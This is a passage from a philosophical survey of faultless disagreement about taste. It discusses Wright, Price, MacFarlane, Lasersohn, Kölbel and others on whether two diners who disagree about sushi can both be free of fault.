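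Wright can't easily reject (EC), because he accepts it for subjects such as taste. In his 1994 reply to Williamson, he used the same idea to argue that a realist must find a discoverable fault in every dispute about rhubarb. But once the proof has shown that the diners are not both free of error, (EC) commits Wright to a discoverable fault too.

Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, argues that Wright gave up divergentism too soon. Divergentism is Davis's name for the view that two people can have all the relevant information, use the same standards and disagree about the same proposition without either being at epistemic fault, although only one of them is right. Davis traces Wright's change of mind to considerations about epistemic peers, people equally well placed to judge a question. Conciliationists hold that someone who finds that a peer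 disagrees with her should become less confident. Suppose two diners disagree about sushi, exactly one of them is right, and their evidence and reasoning are equally good. Each must then admit that they could easily be wrong. A conciliationist will tell both diners to lose confidence, but most people don't react that way to a disagreement about sushi.

A divergentist can reject conciliationism and say that each diner may reasonably keep their view. But divergentists also have to give up (EC) for matters of taste. If a blameless person can have all the relevant information and still hold a false belief about sushi, it is hard to say how anybody could come to know the truth. Divergentists are therefore committed to a fact about sushi that full information and good reasoning needn't reveal, and people mean to deny that there are such facts when they say there is no disputing about taste.

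### Intuitionistic logic

In *On Being in a Quandary* (2001), Wright keeps the principle that truth is knowable and replaces classical logic with intuitionistic logic. Intuitionists think that we may assert "X or Y" only if we are in a position to assert X or to assert Y, or have a method that would lead us to one of them. So they don't accept every instance of "p or not-p", and A1 fails for them at line 9. But they accept the Simple Deduction, because it never uses "p or not-p".

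The conclusion of the Simple Deduction is that it is not the case that neither diner is mistaken. Most of us immediately hear this as "one of them is mistaken". If X stands for "A is mistaken" and Y for "B is mistaken", the inference is:

Not (not-X and not-Y). Therefore, X or Y.

Classical logic allows this inference. Intuitionistic logic doesn't in general, but intuitionists accept it where bivalence is acceptable for X and Y. For example, anyone can work out a 12 percent tip on $80, so an intuitionist may say that one of the diners who disagree about the bill has made a mistake. Nobody has a comparable procedure for judging the taste of sushi. Wright suggested that the proof is sound and that we read too much into its conclusion.

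He supported this with an account of what he calls quandaries. A proposition puts us in a quandary if we don't know what to say about it, don't know how we might find out, and have no reason to think that finding out is possible. His model examples include Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and borderline cases of vague words. In a quandary we have no grounds for insisting that the proposition is either true or false. If "A or B has made a mistake about sushi" puts us in a quandary, we needn't assert it.

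*Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb* (Wright 2006) applies this approach to a dispute in which Williamson thinks stewed rhubarb is delicious and Wright dislikes its dry acidity. A bystander can say that the two opinions aren't both true without saying that either man is mistaken. This also explains why neither man need lose confidence. Each would have to consider that he might be at fault only if they had to accept that one of them was.

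The first of Kölbel's two complaints is that the intuitionist still has to deny that the disagreement is faultless, because the Simple Deduction proves that it isn't. Wright wrote that in such a case "there need be nothing about which either disputant is mistaken". Kölbel replies that Wright can consistently say this only if it doesn't imply that possibly neither is mistaken. When a realist says that one of the disputants is wrong, the intuitionist can decline to agree but can't say that the realist is mistaken. Kölbel thinks this leaves the intuitionist worse off than Wright was in 1992, when he could at least say that both disputants were blameless in a sense.

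The other complaint is that when A and B disagree about whether sardines are tasty, it can't be a quandary which of them is mistaken, because we easily make up our minds about whether sardines are tasty. If I think that they are and B thinks that they aren't, I seem to know what to say, namely that B is mistaken. This is a good objection to applying the idea of a quandary to people who have an opinion, but a weaker one to applying it to a bystander who has never eaten sardines and so doesn't know what to say.

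Wright came to a similar conclusion himself. A bystander may decline to say that one of the diners is mistaken, but each diner has taken a side. A thinks that sushi is delicious, so A has to regard B's opinion as false, and B has to regard A's as false. Neither can honestly say "your opinion is as good as mine". Wright had already noticed this in 2006 and tried to deal with it by treating truth as relative, but by 2021 he had given that up because he thought it left the two people without a genuine disagreement. The intuitionist reply keeps both of Kölbel's premises and gives up a rule of classical logic, but only people who have no opinion about the food can be tolerant in the way it allows.

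### Falsity without fault

Wright set out four requirements in 2021 that he thinks a defence of the ordinary view of taste has to satisfy:

- **Genuine Disagreement.** If I am rational, I will treat any reason to think that you are judging correctly as a reason to think that I am mistaken. Someone in New York who says that the weather is stifling and someone in Scotland who says that it is cool don't disagree in this sense, because each can accept what the other says about the place where they are.
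- **Faultlessness.** Neither person need have any procedural or alethic fault.
- **Sustainability.** Neither person need lose confidence merely on learning that the other disagrees.
- **Parity.** The people who disagree, and not only bystanders, can recognise that neither of them is at fault.

The intuitionist reply fails on Parity. Wright now suggests that one person can regard another's opinion as false without finding fault with it. In most subjects, to call an opinion false is to say that it misrepresents how things are. But Wright holds that truth can be a different property in different subjects, and he thinks it may be a very thin one in a subject that is only minimally truth-apt. There is then nothing more to the truth of "Sushi is delicious" than the rule that it is true if and only if sushi is delicious. When A calls B's opinion false, A only expresses disagreement with it. Wright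 calls this "merely minimal falsity".

He therefore finds nothing wrong with the reasoning in the Simple Deduction, but objects that line 3 equates being faultless with not being mistaken. The proof shows that the diners are not both free of mistakes, but if a mistake about sushi is just a minimally false opinion, it doesn't follow that either is at fault. In Kölbel's terms, Wright keeps (ES) and, for matters of taste, gives up (T) in any sense in which a mistake is a fault. He has to give up (T*) in that sense too.

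Kölbel considered restricting (T) to subjects where people ought to agree, but rejected the idea because it would then sometimes be no mistake to believe that sardines are tasty when they are not, and "surely" we don't want to allow that. He prefers to say that each person should believe what is true from his or her own perspective, which keeps truth as a standard but lets it vary between people. Wright can answer that someone may still be wrong to say that sardines are tasty if she hasn't tried them or has a mouth full of toothpaste. But the rules she has broken are about when to say such things, and none of them requires her to say only what is true.

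### An argument against thin truth

This proposal conflicts with an argument from the first chapter of *Truth and Objectivity*, which Wright calls the Inflationary Argument. By (ES), it is true that not-p if and only if not-p. Also by (ES), not-p if and only if it is not true that p. Putting these together, we get:

It is true that not-p if and only if it is not true that p.

The corresponding claim about what we are entitled to assert is false. A dinner guest who has never tried sushi isn't entitled to assert that it is delicious, but this doesn't entitle him to assert that it isn't. So truth and assertibility can differ, even in a subject that is only minimally truth-apt. Yet both seem to guide what we say, because a reason to regard a claim as true is also a reason to assert it. In 1992 Wright concluded that truth is a standard distinct from having good grounds. If so, someone with good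 grounds for a false opinion about sushi has still failed to meet a standard, which looks like a fault.

Wright now thinks we can explain the difference between truth and assertibility without such a standard. Besides rules about when to assert something, speakers follow rules about when to deny it, stay neutral or take a claim back. The guest ought to stay neutral, and a rule about neutrality is enough to explain why. This answers the argument in the guest's case. But these rules are now all Wright has left to explain how someone can go wrong about taste, so he needs to say what they are.

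### "It is delicious" and "I find it delicious"

Wright approaches the rules by comparing what he calls the objectifying idiom with subjective reports. "Sushi is delicious" and "The party is going to be fun" are in the objectifying idiom, while "I find sushi delicious" and "I'm going to enjoy the party" are subjective reports. Finding sushi delicious normally entitles a person to say that it is delicious. But the objectifying claim is stronger, and people often retreat from it to the report. In one of Wright's examples, Filippo says that the sushi is delicious, discovers that everyone else at the table regrets ordering it, and falls back on saying that he, at any rate, is enjoying it.

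Anything that makes it wrong to say "it is delicious", while leaving "I find it delicious" untouched, is what Wright calls a defeater. He gives a provisional list of four:

- **Stability.** Someone who sometimes enjoys an evening of bridge and sometimes gets bored, for no clear reason, can say "I am enjoying the cards tonight" but shouldn't say "Bridge is fun".
- **Community.** A widespread lack of agreement often defeats the claim. Patrick calls a rollercoaster terrific fun, sees his companions' grey faces and retreats to saying that he is enjoying it.
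- **Robustness.** More important values can override a response, however many people share it. The comedian Tommy Cooper slid down the stage curtain during a trick, and the audience laughed until they realised that he was having what turned out to be a fatal heart attack. They had found it funny, but it wasn't funny.
- **Typicality.** The response may come from an abnormal condition, such as laughing gas, depression, recent chemotherapy or the taste of toothpaste.

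The defeaters needn't work the same way for every word. Wright thinks moral considerations can show that something isn't funny, but he is less sure about "delicious". Learning how foie gras is made may give people a good reason never to eat it, without giving them a reason to deny that it is delicious.

Wright explains the defeaters by asking why it is useful to speak in a way that follows these rules. People enjoy many things more in company, share many of their reactions and can educate their tastes, and cooks and comedians can learn what produces the reactions. So it helps to be able to put a reaction forward as something that others might share and can rely on, instead of merely reporting it. This explains why we wouldn't call a rollercoaster fun just because one passenger liked it on one day. Wright rejects another natural explanation, that "Sushi is delicious" describes a fact about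 sushi and our reactions are more or less reliable evidence of it, because it would bring back the richer kind of truth.

Two people then disagree faultlessly if three conditions hold. First, her reactions entitle one of them to assert the claim, and his entitle the other to deny it. Second, no further information would oblige either of them to back down. Third, the subject has no additional standard of correctness, such as truth in a richer sense. A realist about taste will reject the third condition, and Wright's account gives him no reason to accept it. The account describes only how faultless disagreement could be possible if that condition holds.

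The Community defeater is hard to reconcile with Sustainability, and it revives the divided-audience problem that Piazza's argument raised for comedy. If a table splits five against five over the sushi, both sides may have to retreat to reporting their own reactions, and then they no longer contradict each other. Wright says only that disagreement "often" acts as a defeater, so he can allow exceptions, but he would need to explain why an evenly divided table is an exception.

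The account may also fit some subjects better than others. *Disagreement and the Normativity of Truth beneath Cognitive Command* (Ferrari 2014), a doctoral thesis supervised by Wright, sets out similar requirements and defeaters and compares taste with comedy and morals. Ferrari argues that truth places an obligation on us in morals but not in matters of taste. We care more about agreeing on whether capital punishment is wrong than on whether sushi is delicious. If he is right, someone who gives up (T) for food still has to decide what to say about morals, even if both subjects lack cognitive command.

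### Price on disagreement without friction

Price (2022), in *Global expressivism and alethic pluralism*, asks what use people have for a standard of truth beyond the standards of speaking sincerely and having good grounds for what one says. He imagines a community, the Mo'ans, who voice their opinions but have no standard of truth, and he calls their utterances merely opinionated assertions. If one Mo'an says that a bridge is safe and another says that it isn't, neither thinks the other has got anything wrong, and they have no particular reason to discuss it. They are like diners telling a waiter whether they want coffee.

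Price thinks we would be worse off if we talked like this. Because we treat people who disagree with us as wrong, we challenge them, they give their reasons, and the better-supported opinion has a chance to win. Kölbel, discussing Price's earlier work, agrees that this is valuable but doesn't think we need it everywhere. It makes sense to require people to agree on whether there are 25 chairs in a room, but it would be "crazy", he says, to require them to agree on whether sardines are tasty, since what someone should believe about that depends partly on how the fish affects them.

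Price objects that Wright withdraws the accusation of fault too easily and too early. If A and B both know that in talk about sushi "false" only expresses disagreement, why should they care that each calls the other's opinion false? Wright can answer that people enjoy food more when they share their enjoyment. But diners may have a reason to coordinate their orders, for instance if the kitchen won't make a pot of tea for one, and they still don't accuse each other of error when their orders differ. So the wish to share an experience explains why A might try to win B over, but not why A would tell B that he was wrong.

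The timing matters because, in many disputes, each person at first treats the other as mistaken and only later stops doing so. Price takes an example from the philosopher Lionel Shapiro. Dr Adams says that it's possible that a patient has Lyme disease, and Dr Brown says that it isn't. They then discover that only Brown has seen the latest test results, which rule the disease out. Brown still denies that Lyme disease is possible, but no longer thinks that Adams made a mistake in saying it was. Price argues that Wright's account makes it hard to see why people who understood this kind of talk would ever have thought that there was a fault.

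Price also doubts Wright's explanation of the cases in which there is a fault, which connects fault with misrepresenting the facts. Suppose two Mo'ans each claim to have represented the facts accurately and say that the other hasn't. This is just another difference of opinion, and if they didn't mind the first one, they won't mind this one. Price concludes that people must already treat disagreement as something that matters, and that they express this attitude by calling each other's claims true or false.

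Price's alternative is to presume fault in disagreements on every subject and let people cancel the presumption by saying things like "Well, that's just my own view", which he calls using an escape hatch. He compares this to a game of paintball in which players can shout "Time out!". He says that Wright takes away the players' weapons, whereas his own approach is to let them play and trust them to stop when it makes sense. People use the escape hatches sooner and more often for food than for the age of the Earth, but Price thinks that every subject has them.

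On this view (T) holds as a presumption that people can set aside. This fits many arguments about food, in which people insist for a few minutes and then say "each to their own". The view doesn't satisfy Parity while the argument lasts, because each person treats the other as being at fault until somebody uses an escape hatch. It also makes the difference between taste and fact a matter of degree. The diners who disagree about the tip can say "Let's agree to differ" and stop accusing each other, but one of them has still got the sum wrong. Price explains when people stop finding fault with each other, but to know whether anyone was at fault we still need a reason to treat the sushi differently from the bill.

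## Dialogues about taste as evidence for objectivism, contextualism and expressivism

The meaning of the word "tasty" might give us a reason to treat the sushi differently from the bill. Most people can tell when a reply sounds wrong, even though they can't define the words they use. So philosophers and linguists write short dialogues about food and roller coasters, judge which ones sound natural, and ask which theory explains those judgments.

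In *Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane (2014) begins with someone who bites into a fresh apple and says "Tasty". Objectivists think she has described the apple, much as she would by calling it red. Contextualists think she has said that it pleases her, or a group she belongs to. Expressivists think she has only voiced her enjoyment, which she could also have done by licking her lips.

### A rule for calling food tasty

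An objectivist may accept that tastiness depends on human responses, for instance that a food is tasty if it pleases a normal human tongue in normal conditions. But she denies that it depends on the peculiarities of any one person's tastes. On her view, a diner with an unusual palate can be wrong about whether sushi is tasty, just as a colour-blind man is wrong when he calls a green fruit red.

MacFarlane's case against objectivism starts from a rule that he thinks we all follow:

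(TP) A speaker who knows first-hand how a food tastes should call it "tasty" if and only if they find the flavour pleasing, and "not tasty" if and only if they don't.

The condition about first-hand knowledge deals with some awkward cases. Someone who has just brushed her teeth doesn't find out how orange juice tastes by sipping it. Even if a critic reports that fried rattlesnake tastes just like fried chicken, a lover of fried chicken shouldn't call rattlesnake tasty until she has tried it.

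MacFarlane argues for TP on the grounds that speakers sound bizarre when they break it. If someone says that she hates the taste of espresso but isn't sure whether it is tasty, we wonder whether she understands the word. He also thinks that "tasty" would lose its point if we stopped following TP, because we use the word to pick out food that we expect to enjoy.

If everybody enjoyed the same foods, an objectivist could easily accept TP, because our enjoyment would be a good sign of some property that the foods share. But even siblings who grew up together like different foods. If one sister loves liver and the other can't stand it, they will reach opposite verdicts by following TP, and the objectivist has to say that one of them is wrong. Everybody knows that the same happens with many other foods. So if objectivism is true, we knowingly rely on a very unreliable method.

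MacFarlane doubts that each of us believes our own palate is the accurate one, because we aren't so sure of ourselves about flavours such as saltiness. Someone who tastes no salt in a soup that everyone else finds salty will wonder whether she has a cold, but she won't doubt her palate if she likes a soup that everyone else dislikes.

An objectivist could reply that people who are bad at something often lack the skill to notice. MacFarlane cites an experiment by Kruger and Dunning in which students who scored in the bottom quarter on a grammar test placed themselves, on average, at the sixtieth percentile, and became no more modest after seeing other students' answers. We might likewise all be bad judges of tastiness and never find out, because people rarely correct each other about it. MacFarlane finds this hard to believe. Children learn the word when a parent gives them something they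 enjoy and says "tasty", so it's hard to see how it could stand for a property that barely correlates with enjoyment.

He also imagines Sam, who has only ever eaten supermarket apples and enrols in a tasting course that will completely change his tastes. On the first day the instructor gives him four apples and asks which is tastiest. Sam answers straight away, although he expects his tastes to be different in a month. If he thought his palate already tracked objective tastiness, he would have no reason to take the course.

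How unreliable TP would be depends on how much people's tastes differ. If "tasty" means pleasing to a normal tongue, and nine people in ten enjoy chocolate, then nine in ten will be right about chocolate by following TP. But this kind of objectivist has trouble explaining what people say when they know their tastes are unusual. *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* (Lasersohn 2005) describes John, who is cataloguing his paper clips and is excited about the 2005 models. John can say "This is fun!" even if he knows nobody else would enjoy it. If "fun" meant fun for normal people, he would have to say that it isn't fun, although he is having fun.

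An objectivist could also treat "tasty" as Williamson treats vague words and say there is a fact about what is tasty but we can't always know it. Lasersohn replies that we are unusually well placed to judge taste. A colour-blind person who sees a red car could be wrong about its colour, but someone who tries the chili and likes it can call it tasty, even if a defect of her tongue makes her experience flavours differently from most people.

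### "What's wrong with it?"

Davies, in *Using “not tasty” at the Dinner Table*, replies that people don't follow TP everywhere. A study of Australian family dinners found that children had to eat whatever was on their plates, and many adults feel a similar obligation when a friend has cooked for them. A guest who wants to leave her food can say "I just don't like it", but under this rule that is no excuse. If she says "This isn't tasty" instead, somebody may ask "What's wrong with it?", and she needs an answer about the food, such as that the pastry is soggy or that Dad used a different brand of gravy. Without one, her remark seems unwarranted, although according to TP she was entitled to make it because she had tasted the food and disliked it.

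Davies considers whether this is only a matter of manners. A guest who knows that the pastry is soggy and keeps quiet is being polite. But a guest who knows that nothing is wrong with it may keep quiet because "It isn't tasty" would wrongly explain why she isn't eating. Davies therefore adds an exception to TP for "not tasty" at such a table. People there rely on their dislike only when it tracks something about the food, much as they rely on their eyesight to call things red. MacFarlane's argument therefore doesn't refute objectivism about "not tasty" in that setting. Davies concedes the argument about "tasty" in every setting, and about "not tasty" when someone is eating an apple alone.

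The example may show only what makes "This isn't tasty" an acceptable excuse, not what makes it true. A guest who silently thinks "this isn't tasty" doesn't seem to lack warrant, although she couldn't defend the remark aloud. The amended rule also forbids her to call even a soggy pastry "not tasty", which doesn't match Davies's own description of the dinner. Davies offers the rule only as a fair summary of a few settings. But the example shows that a rule can seem self-evident when we imagine someone eating alone and still fail in company.

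### Lost disagreement

Contextualism explains TP easily. If "tasty" means tasty to me when I say it, then I can call food tasty whenever I like it. Other words, such as "local", work this way. A bar can be local to Berkeley without being local to San Diego, and when someone says only "a local bar", we have to work out which place she means. We can also say that Tim's lasagna is tasty to Fatma but not to most people. An objectivist has to explain what "to Fatma" adds, since we don't say that someone is five feet tall to Fatma.

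If John says "I'm a doctor" and Mary answers "No, I'm not a doctor!", her "No" is odd, because she hasn't denied anything he said. But if John says "The chili is tasty" and Mary answers "No, the chili is not tasty", her reply sounds normal, and she seems to contradict him. Lasersohn points out that if each of them were only talking about their own tastes, the two exchanges should sound equally odd. MacFarlane makes the same comparison with "local". If Abe, in Anchorage, says that Sarah's favourite bar is a local bar, Sam can reply from Savannah "I agree, but it isn't local to me". But when someone says that a dish is tasty, it would be odd to reply "I agree, but it's not tasty to me".

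This is the problem of lost disagreement. A contextualist may answer that "No" can be a reply to something other than the claim just made. If someone tells me that my wife is very beautiful, I might say "No, we're not married", which rejects an assumption rather than the compliment. MacFarlane replies that Mary negates John's own sentence, and that in such cases "No" normally rejects the whole claim. He also argues that if "Apples are tasty" meant that apples are tasty to the speaker, I could consistently reply to you "That's not true. But apples are tasty", meaning that you don't really like apples, though I do. But that reply sounds contradictory.

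Agreement causes a similar problem. Suppose Sal and Sam both like raisins, and each thinks that the other doesn't. We can truly say that they agree that raisins are tasty. But they don't agree that raisins are tasty to Sal, because Sam thinks Sal dislikes them. Likewise, they don't agree that raisins are tasty to Sam or to both of them.

Contextualists also have difficulty explaining retraction. As a boy, MacFarlane told his mother that fish sticks are tasty, and now that he has tried more foods he thinks he was wrong. If he had said only that they were tasty to him at the time, he would have nothing to take back. Kölbel describes an admirer of Matisse who changes his mind and thinks his earlier belief was false. If that belief had been about his own taste at the time, it would still be true. By contrast, someone who says in Phoenix that any local hardware store sells swamp coolers doesn't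 have to take it back in Boston, where the local stores don't sell them.

In *Faultless disagreement without contradiction*, Berškytė and Stevens (2022) give an argument that doesn't depend on contradiction. Yvonne says a roller coaster, the Big Dipper, is fun, although she knows most people don't like it. Wendy says it isn't fun, and Yvonne answers, "Well, the Big Dipper is fun for me". If "fun" in her first claim had meant "fun for Yvonne", her answer would only repeat it, but she seems to have retreated to a more modest claim.

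### Lasersohn's attempts to repair contextualism

Lasersohn tries several other analyses before rejecting contextualism. On one of them, people who call something fun mean that it is fun for a group that includes the listener. Suppose John and Mary are on a roller coaster, John says "This is fun!" and Mary says "No, this isn't fun!" If he meant that the ride is fun for both of them, she has refuted him, since she knows she isn't enjoying herself.

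But suppose Mary speaks first and says "This is not fun", and John replies "Oh, yes it is!" If the ride has to be fun for everyone in the group, Mary's remark has already settled the matter, and John seems to be telling her that she is wrong about her own feelings. If something is instead fun for a group when most members enjoy it, John could believe that Mary is an exception, but then they would be arguing about whether most of the group enjoyed the ride. If Mary hated it, a survey showing that most of them did won't convince her that it was fun.

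MacFarlane adds that the group analysis gives up TP. If I like orange juice, I would call it tasty even if I knew that some of my listeners don't like it. And if "Licorice is tasty" meant that everybody in the conversation likes licorice, the speaker should withdraw the claim as soon as one person shows dislike for it, but people often keep arguing.

Another proposal is that "This is fun" means that it is fun for someone. Lasersohn finds an analysis of this kind in earlier work by the linguist Gennaro Chierchia. On this proposal, John and Mary make contradictory claims, as we want, but Mary's is obviously false. She knows that plenty of people enjoy roller coasters, and she can still sincerely say that this one isn't fun. If the sentence instead means that it is fun for people in general, we can no longer explain what John says about his paper clips.

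Lasersohn also rejects the idea that John and Mary are arguing about what the word "fun" means, or about whose tastes are relevant in their conversation. He objects that we can report their dispute by saying "John thinks that roller coasters are fun, but Mary thinks that they aren't". In the standard semantic theory, developed by David Kaplan, "thinks that" connects a person with the content of the words that follow, so the report is about what John and Mary believe about roller coasters, not about words. The hidden "for me" doesn't explain the report either, because in Kaplan's system the context stays the same throughout the sentence, so "fun" would have to mean fun for the same person in both halves.

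This objection is weaker than the others, because Lasersohn admits in a footnote that the same problem may arise for "tall". Suppose John and Mary both know that Feynman is five feet nine and disagree only about whether that counts as tall. We could still say that John believes Feynman is tall and Mary believes he isn't. If so, either the standard account of "thinks that" is wrong or such reports can describe disagreements about how to use a word.

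Lasersohn concludes that John and Mary assert and deny the same content, and that its truth varies from person to person. He argues partly by elimination and admits that he hasn't ruled out every alternative. Contextualists have since proposed several others.

### How contextualists explain the disagreement

Many contextualists now accept that the two diners say compatible things, and they look for the conflict in something else that the diners do or convey. Dan López de Sa suggests that people who argue about taste take it for granted that their tastes are alike. If so, the argument should end once they find out that their tastes differ. Isidora Stojanovic holds that in some cases one person is wrong and in others the two are talking past each other. If each of them says they meant only that the ice cream is or isn't delicious to their own taste, there is nothing left to argue about.

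In *Illocutionary Disagreement in Faultless Disagreement*, Karczewska (2021) accepts that these proposals explain many conversations, but she thinks they miss those in which both people openly speak from their own perspective, know that their tastes differ, and still feel that they disagree.

People who disagree about taste may also be arguing about how to use the word "tasty". *Metalinguistic Negotiations and Two Senses of Taste* (Bordonaba-Plou, 2021) discusses such disputes, which philosophers call metalinguistic negotiations. Suppose Robert has half a million dollars in the bank. He counts as rich in most conversations but not at a meeting of billionaires, so two people who know exactly how much he has can still argue about whether to call him rich. Tastiness also comes in degrees, and two cooks planning a menu might argue about whether artichokes are tasty because they have to agree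 on what is tasty enough to serve.

This proposal is more plausible than the view Lasersohn rejected, because the cooks are arguing about how they should use the word, not about what it already means. Karczewska agrees with other critics that if a dispute were really about words, it should stop seeming like a disagreement once the speakers were told so. That is a good objection to López de Sa's proposal but a weaker one here, since cooks who realise they are negotiating still have to settle a menu. The negotiation proposal has more difficulty explaining a dispute between two strangers who aren't sharing a meal and have nothing to coordinate. MacFarlane also observes that Mary could say "What you asserted is false", which is about John's claim, not his choice of words.

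Zakkou's *Faultless Disagreement* (2019) defends contextualism without assuming that the speakers want a common standard. In her example, Hannah says that licorice is tasty and Sarah says that it isn't. Both rely on their own reactions, as they would if one said "I'm tired" and the other "I'm not tired". But Sarah can't naturally reply "Oh really? Well, licorice is not tasty". She would say "No, it isn't", as she would if they disagreed about the year Angela Merkel was born.

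Zakkou explains this by supposing that each woman communicates two things. Hannah says that licorice is tasty to her and conveys that her standard of taste is superior. Sarah says that it isn't tasty to her and conveys that *her* standard is superior. Both literal statements are true, and the women disagree about whose taste is better. But their standards can't both be superior, so at least one of them has conveyed something false, unless the truth about superiority is itself a matter of perspective. We could therefore repeat the proof against faultless disagreement for the claim that Hannah has better taste than Sarah.

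Karczewska attributes the conflict in dialogues about taste to what speakers do with their words. When Amy says "Brussels sprouts are tasty", she says that they are tasty to her, but she also praises them. Praise invites the listener to share certain commitments, such as a plan to have sprouts for dinner, and Betty declines by saying "No, Brussels sprouts are not tasty at all". Karczewska compares this with a dialogue about Chris's promotion, in which Amy congratulates him on the bonus he will get and Betty says "No, condolences", because he will have no more free weekends. Betty's "No" makes sense even though she hasn't contradicted any claim of Amy's.

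The comparison explains "No" better than it explains "That's false". Betty could say "That's false" about the sprouts, but not in reply to congratulations. The comparison is also hard to extend to unspoken opinions. Suppose Amy thinks that sprouts are tasty and Betty thinks that they aren't, but they have never met or said anything about sprouts. They still seem to disagree, although neither has praised or voiced disapproval of anything.

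### Expressivism

Kölbel argued that expressivists either fail to account for the contradiction between the diners, as Ayer does, or allow the proof to be restated, as Blackburn does. The dialogues support the first half of this dilemma. If "This is fun" only voiced enjoyment, it would work like "Whee!" But Mary can answer "That's not true!" when John says "This is fun!" and not when he shouts "Whee!"

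Charles Stevenson thought people could disagree in attitude. If Lizzie likes Sam and Sal hates him, each can give reasons and try to change the other's attitude, so they can have something like an argument. But MacFarlane points out that if Lizzie says "I like Sam!", Sal can't answer "You're wrong, I hate him". He also notes that we can take back an earlier claim that peaty whiskies aren't tasty, whereas a man who leers at a stranger and then learns she works for him can't take back the leer.

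Expressivists also have to explain sentences in which nobody voices a liking. A diner who asks "Is that tasty?" isn't praising the food, and neither is someone who says "If that's tasty, he'll eat it". Peter Geach used such sentences in the 1960s to press an objection that he traced to Gottlob Frege. Consider an argument adapted from one of Lasersohn's:

If there is a loop, the ride is fun.
There is a loop.
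Therefore, the ride is fun.

This is a valid argument. But someone who asserts the first line hasn't expressed any enjoyment, because she may not know whether there is a loop. The argument is valid only if "is fun" means the same in the first line and the conclusion, so its meaning can't just be the expression of enjoyment.

Expressivists have tried to answer Geach for decades. The easiest solution is to let "The roller coaster is fun" have an ordinary content that can be true or false, and then add the expression of an attitude. Berškytė and Stevens do this in their expressive-relativism. When Yvonne says that roller coasters are fun and Wendy says that they aren't, Wendy denies the same content that Yvonne asserts. Its truth depends on whose perspective we take. Each woman says something true from her own, so neither is at fault. The words also express Yvonne's liking and Wendy's dislike.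 Berškytė and Stevens think the disagreement lies in this clash of attitudes, in which each woman refuses to share the other's perspective.

Lasersohn says that the women disagree because one asserts what the other denies. Berškytė and Stevens need an explanation that doesn't rely on contradiction, because they accept, in the case of taste, another argument of Frege's, that if something were true only for the person who believes it, different people's opinions couldn't contradict each other.

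The hybrid theory can handle questions and conditionals because it gives taste sentences an ordinary content. It also handles "That's false" better than Ayer's view does, since Wendy can say that Yvonne's claim is false from her own perspective. MacFarlane treats the naturalness of "That's false" as a sign of disagreement, but the hybrid theory would explain it by the shared content, and Berškytė and Stevens don't think that content is the source of the disagreement. Expressed attitudes may explain why the argument feels personal, but they don't obviously explain why people call each other's opinions false.

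### What the dialogues can settle

In *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, Michele Palmira asks how far the appearance of faultless disagreement can help us choose between theories. For it to help, we have to describe it without assuming any of the theories, and what we describe has to be hard to explain and specific to subjects such as taste. In Palmira's example, Bob says that aubergines are tasty and Margaret says that they aren't. On Palmira's description, they disagree about a proposition, neither has made an error from anyone's point of view, and they are faultless because what they believe is true.

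No theory that Palmira examines fits all of this. On a contextualist view, Bob and Margaret both believe something true, but their beliefs don't conflict. A realist such as Karl Schafer can say that both formed their opinions properly by following their own reactions, but on his view one opinion is still false. Palmira argues that the theories of Kölbel and Lasersohn, on which truth varies from person to person, also fail.

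If we keep the description, the appearance of faultless disagreement counts against all of these theories and doesn't tell us which to prefer. If we relax the description to suit one of them, the appearance loses its special importance. For example, Schafer calls people faultless when they have formed their beliefs properly, but on that definition faultless disagreement isn't peculiar to taste. Someone who denies that there is a tree in the courtyard because a demon has secretly tampered with their eyesight also disagrees faultlessly with a companion who can see it.

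The first half of the dilemma is less of a threat than it looks. If Bob's and Margaret's beliefs are both true, and not just true from somebody's perspective, then aubergines are both tasty and not tasty. Unless we accept contradictions, nothing could fit Palmira's description, so failing to fit it is no objection to a theory. We should therefore give less weight to the bare impression that both people are right. MacFarlane's argument relies on narrower judgements about which replies and retractions sound natural. Palmira acknowledges that it doesn't rely on that impression.

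Judgements about which replies sound natural rule out some theories. If "tasty" just meant "tasty to me", Mary's "No, it isn't" in reply to "The chili is tasty" would sound as odd as her "No, I'm not" in reply to "I'm a doctor". If "This is fun" were just a cheer, nobody could answer "That's not true". But López de Sa, Zakkou and Karczewska all accept that Mary's reply about the chili is natural, and each explains it by something the speakers convey or do besides stating their tastes. Choosing between their accounts requires other cases, such as disagreements between people who never speak to each other.

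Philosophers also differ in their judgments about such dialogues. Wright's Patrick stops calling the rollercoaster fun when he sees that his companions aren't enjoying it. MacFarlane thinks someone can go on calling licorice tasty after learning that her companion hates it. Kölbel, whom Berškytė and Stevens cite, thinks we can say without contradiction that the Big Dipper is fun but not fun for me. By a rule like TP for "fun", the speaker shouldn't call it fun unless she is speaking for other people. We can ask a large number of speakers about such cases, since thinking up more dialogues won't settle the differences.

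Even if everyone agreed about the dialogues, we would only know how people treat disagreements about taste, and people may be wrong to treat them that way. Davies mentions Hirvonen, who defends objectivism by arguing that it isn't implausible that we are systematically mistaken about what is tasty. Dialogues can't refute her, because she can accept that every reply sounds as MacFarlane says it does. The better objection is MacFarlane's question of how "tasty" came to stand for a property we so often fail to detect, when we learned the word from parents who said it as we enjoyed our food.

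## Truth relative to a person in Kölbel and Lasersohn

If "tasty" doesn't stand for a property that we are all trying to detect, the claim that sushi is tasty may be true for some people and false for others. Kölbel and Lasersohn both built theories on this idea, and Lasersohn did most of his work before he learned of Kölbel's. They agree with objectivists that when two diners disagree about sushi, one asserts exactly what the other denies, but they also agree with contextualists that the truth of the claim depends on somebody's tastes. On their view, the same content is true relative to one diner and false relative to the other.

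This position is a form of relativism. It extends an idea many philosophers already accept, that the same content can be true in some circumstances and false in others. Some hold that "Socrates is sitting" expresses the same content at noon and at one o'clock, and that this content is true at noon and false at one if he has got up in between. Most hold that a content can be actually true but false in some other possible world, meaning a complete way things might have been. Grace Kelly became an actress, but in a possible world where she became a nurse instead, the content that she became an actress is false.

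Kölbel points out that two people who are talking to each other are always in the same possible world but can have different tastes. So if they disagree about Grace Kelly's career, they cannot each be right relative to a different world. But if truth depends on tastes, they can hold contradictory opinions that are each true relative to the person who holds them.

### Perspectives and the revised norm

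Kölbel begins with the idea that people learning their first language also learn rules about when a belief is justified. For some subjects, such as the number of chairs in a room, the rules require people to agree. Children don't learn a rule like this for the taste of ice cream. A teacher who dislikes chocolate ice cream will usually let a child believe that it is delicious. However, she will correct a child who calls it delicious but has no inclination to eat any, because he hasn't understood the word.

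Kölbel calls a proposition discretionary if the rules for believing it allow people to differ. The proposition that sardines are tasty is discretionary, because fish affects people differently.

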